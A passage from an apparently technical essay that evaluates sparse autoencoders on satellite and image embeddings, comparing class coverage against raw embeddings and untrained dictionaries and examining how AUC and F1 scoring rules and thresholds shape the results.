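| BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 1,024 | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | 1,024 | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 1,024 | 120 | 88 |

Principal components are the embedding's directions of greatest variance. The raw embedding covers more classes than any SAE at both levels, although each SAE has 16 times as many candidates. On Tessera, another satellite model, the raw embedding covers 127 classes at the stricter level, compared with 45 to 98 for the SAEs.

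Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained dictionary's F1 from the trained SAE's. Doing the same with class counts leaves the Matryoshka SAE with 26 classes at the 0.60 threshold and 38 at 0.65. The ReLU SAE matches fewer classes than the untrained dictionary at both thresholds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that SAEs can learn different dictionaries on each training run. Every row here comes from a single run, so small gaps may be due to chance.

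The counts also overstate the number of distinct concepts. For example, eight of the 14 maps have their own class for water, so one good water detector can cover several classes.

### What an AUC of 0.60 can distinguish

If we treat a latent as simply on or off,

AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

An AUC of 0.60 requires the recall to exceed the false-positive rate by only 0.2. A latent that fires on a fifth of a class's squares and nowhere else passes, with an F1 of 0.33. A latent that fires on 60% of the class's squares and 40% of all other squares also passes, but its F1 is only 0.03 if the class covers 1% of the land.

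The AUC threshold of 0.60 rules out chance when the sample is large. With 2,500 squares in each class, the AUC of an unrelated unit has a standard error of about 0.008, so 0.60 is 12 standard errors above 0.5. With only 50 in each class, the standard error is 0.058, and some of 1,024 unrelated units would probably pass.

A pass therefore shows that a unit is associated with the class, but not that the unit detects it well. It also doesn't show that training isolated the concept, because the untrained dictionary passes for three quarters of the classes. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes 32 classes for the untrained dictionary, 20 for the Matryoshka SAE and 4 for the raw embedding, so many of the weakest matches belong to sparse units.

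Sparse units are at a disadvantage here because they give most squares the same value, zero, while a raw dimension can rank them all. Benson and colleagues point out that a latent that rarely fires must fire on at least 30% of a class to reach 0.65. The average latent fires on 1.6% of squares, so it could reach 0.65 only for a class that covers about 5% of the land or less, even if it never fired outside that class.

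They set the threshold for calling a unit "aligned" with a class at an AUC of 0.65, partly because the maps contain errors and sometimes contradict each other. But random errors alone would hardly require such a low threshold. If 10% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative labels were wrong, a unit with a true AUC of 0.90 would still have a measured AUC of 0.82. A perfect unit would fall to 0.65 only if 35% of the labels in each group were wrong.

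Coverage also doesn't show whether a unit is specific to one concept. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broad groups and found that the median raw dimension was aligned with 12 of them, while 88% of the Matryoshka latents were aligned with at most one. But most of those latents were aligned with none, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did equally well, so this specificity comes from sparsity rather than from what the dictionary learned. When they picked the most specific aligned unit for each of several groups, the raw dimensions still detected the groups better, with an average AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the latents.

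### Exchanging the two scoring rules

The two studies differ in nearly every choice that affects the result.

| | Birds and objects | Satellite embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | as in the dataset | half |
| Activations | on above zero | full ranking |
| Score | F1 | AUC |
| Summary | average of the best scores | number of classes that pass |
| Upper reference | linear probes | none |

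Neither study reports the other's score, but the formulas allow a rough comparison. For an attribute present in 10% of images, any latent with an F1 of at least 0.33 would reach an AUC of 0.60, and some with an F1 of only 0.23 would too. Under the satellite rule, Klotz and colleagues would therefore have counted many mediocre latents as successes. The gap between latents and probes would have shrunk, because a perfect probe and a weak latent each add one class to the count.

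Scoring the satellite embeddings by F1 with a cutoff of zero would have penalized the raw dimensions most. If a dimension is positive on half of all squares, its F1 for a class on 1% of them can't exceed 0.04. A sparse latent that fires on a fifth of the class and nowhere else would score 0.33. The SAEs could then have ranked far above the raw embedding, although the embedding contains all the information the SAEs receive. A separate cutoff for each dimension would make the comparison fairer.

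*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* offers some evidence that a stricter score can favour SAEs. It counts a class as covered only if average precision, which falls when false positives outnumber true ones, reaches 0.3. On a dataset of labelled scenes, a ReLU SAE covered 26% of the classes and principal components covered 8%. Adding Matryoshka training raised the SAE's coverage to 41%. The score may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the image model and labels differ from those in the satellite study and the SAE had 16,384 candidate latents. Testing an untrained SAE of the same size would show how much of the lead comes from having more candidates.
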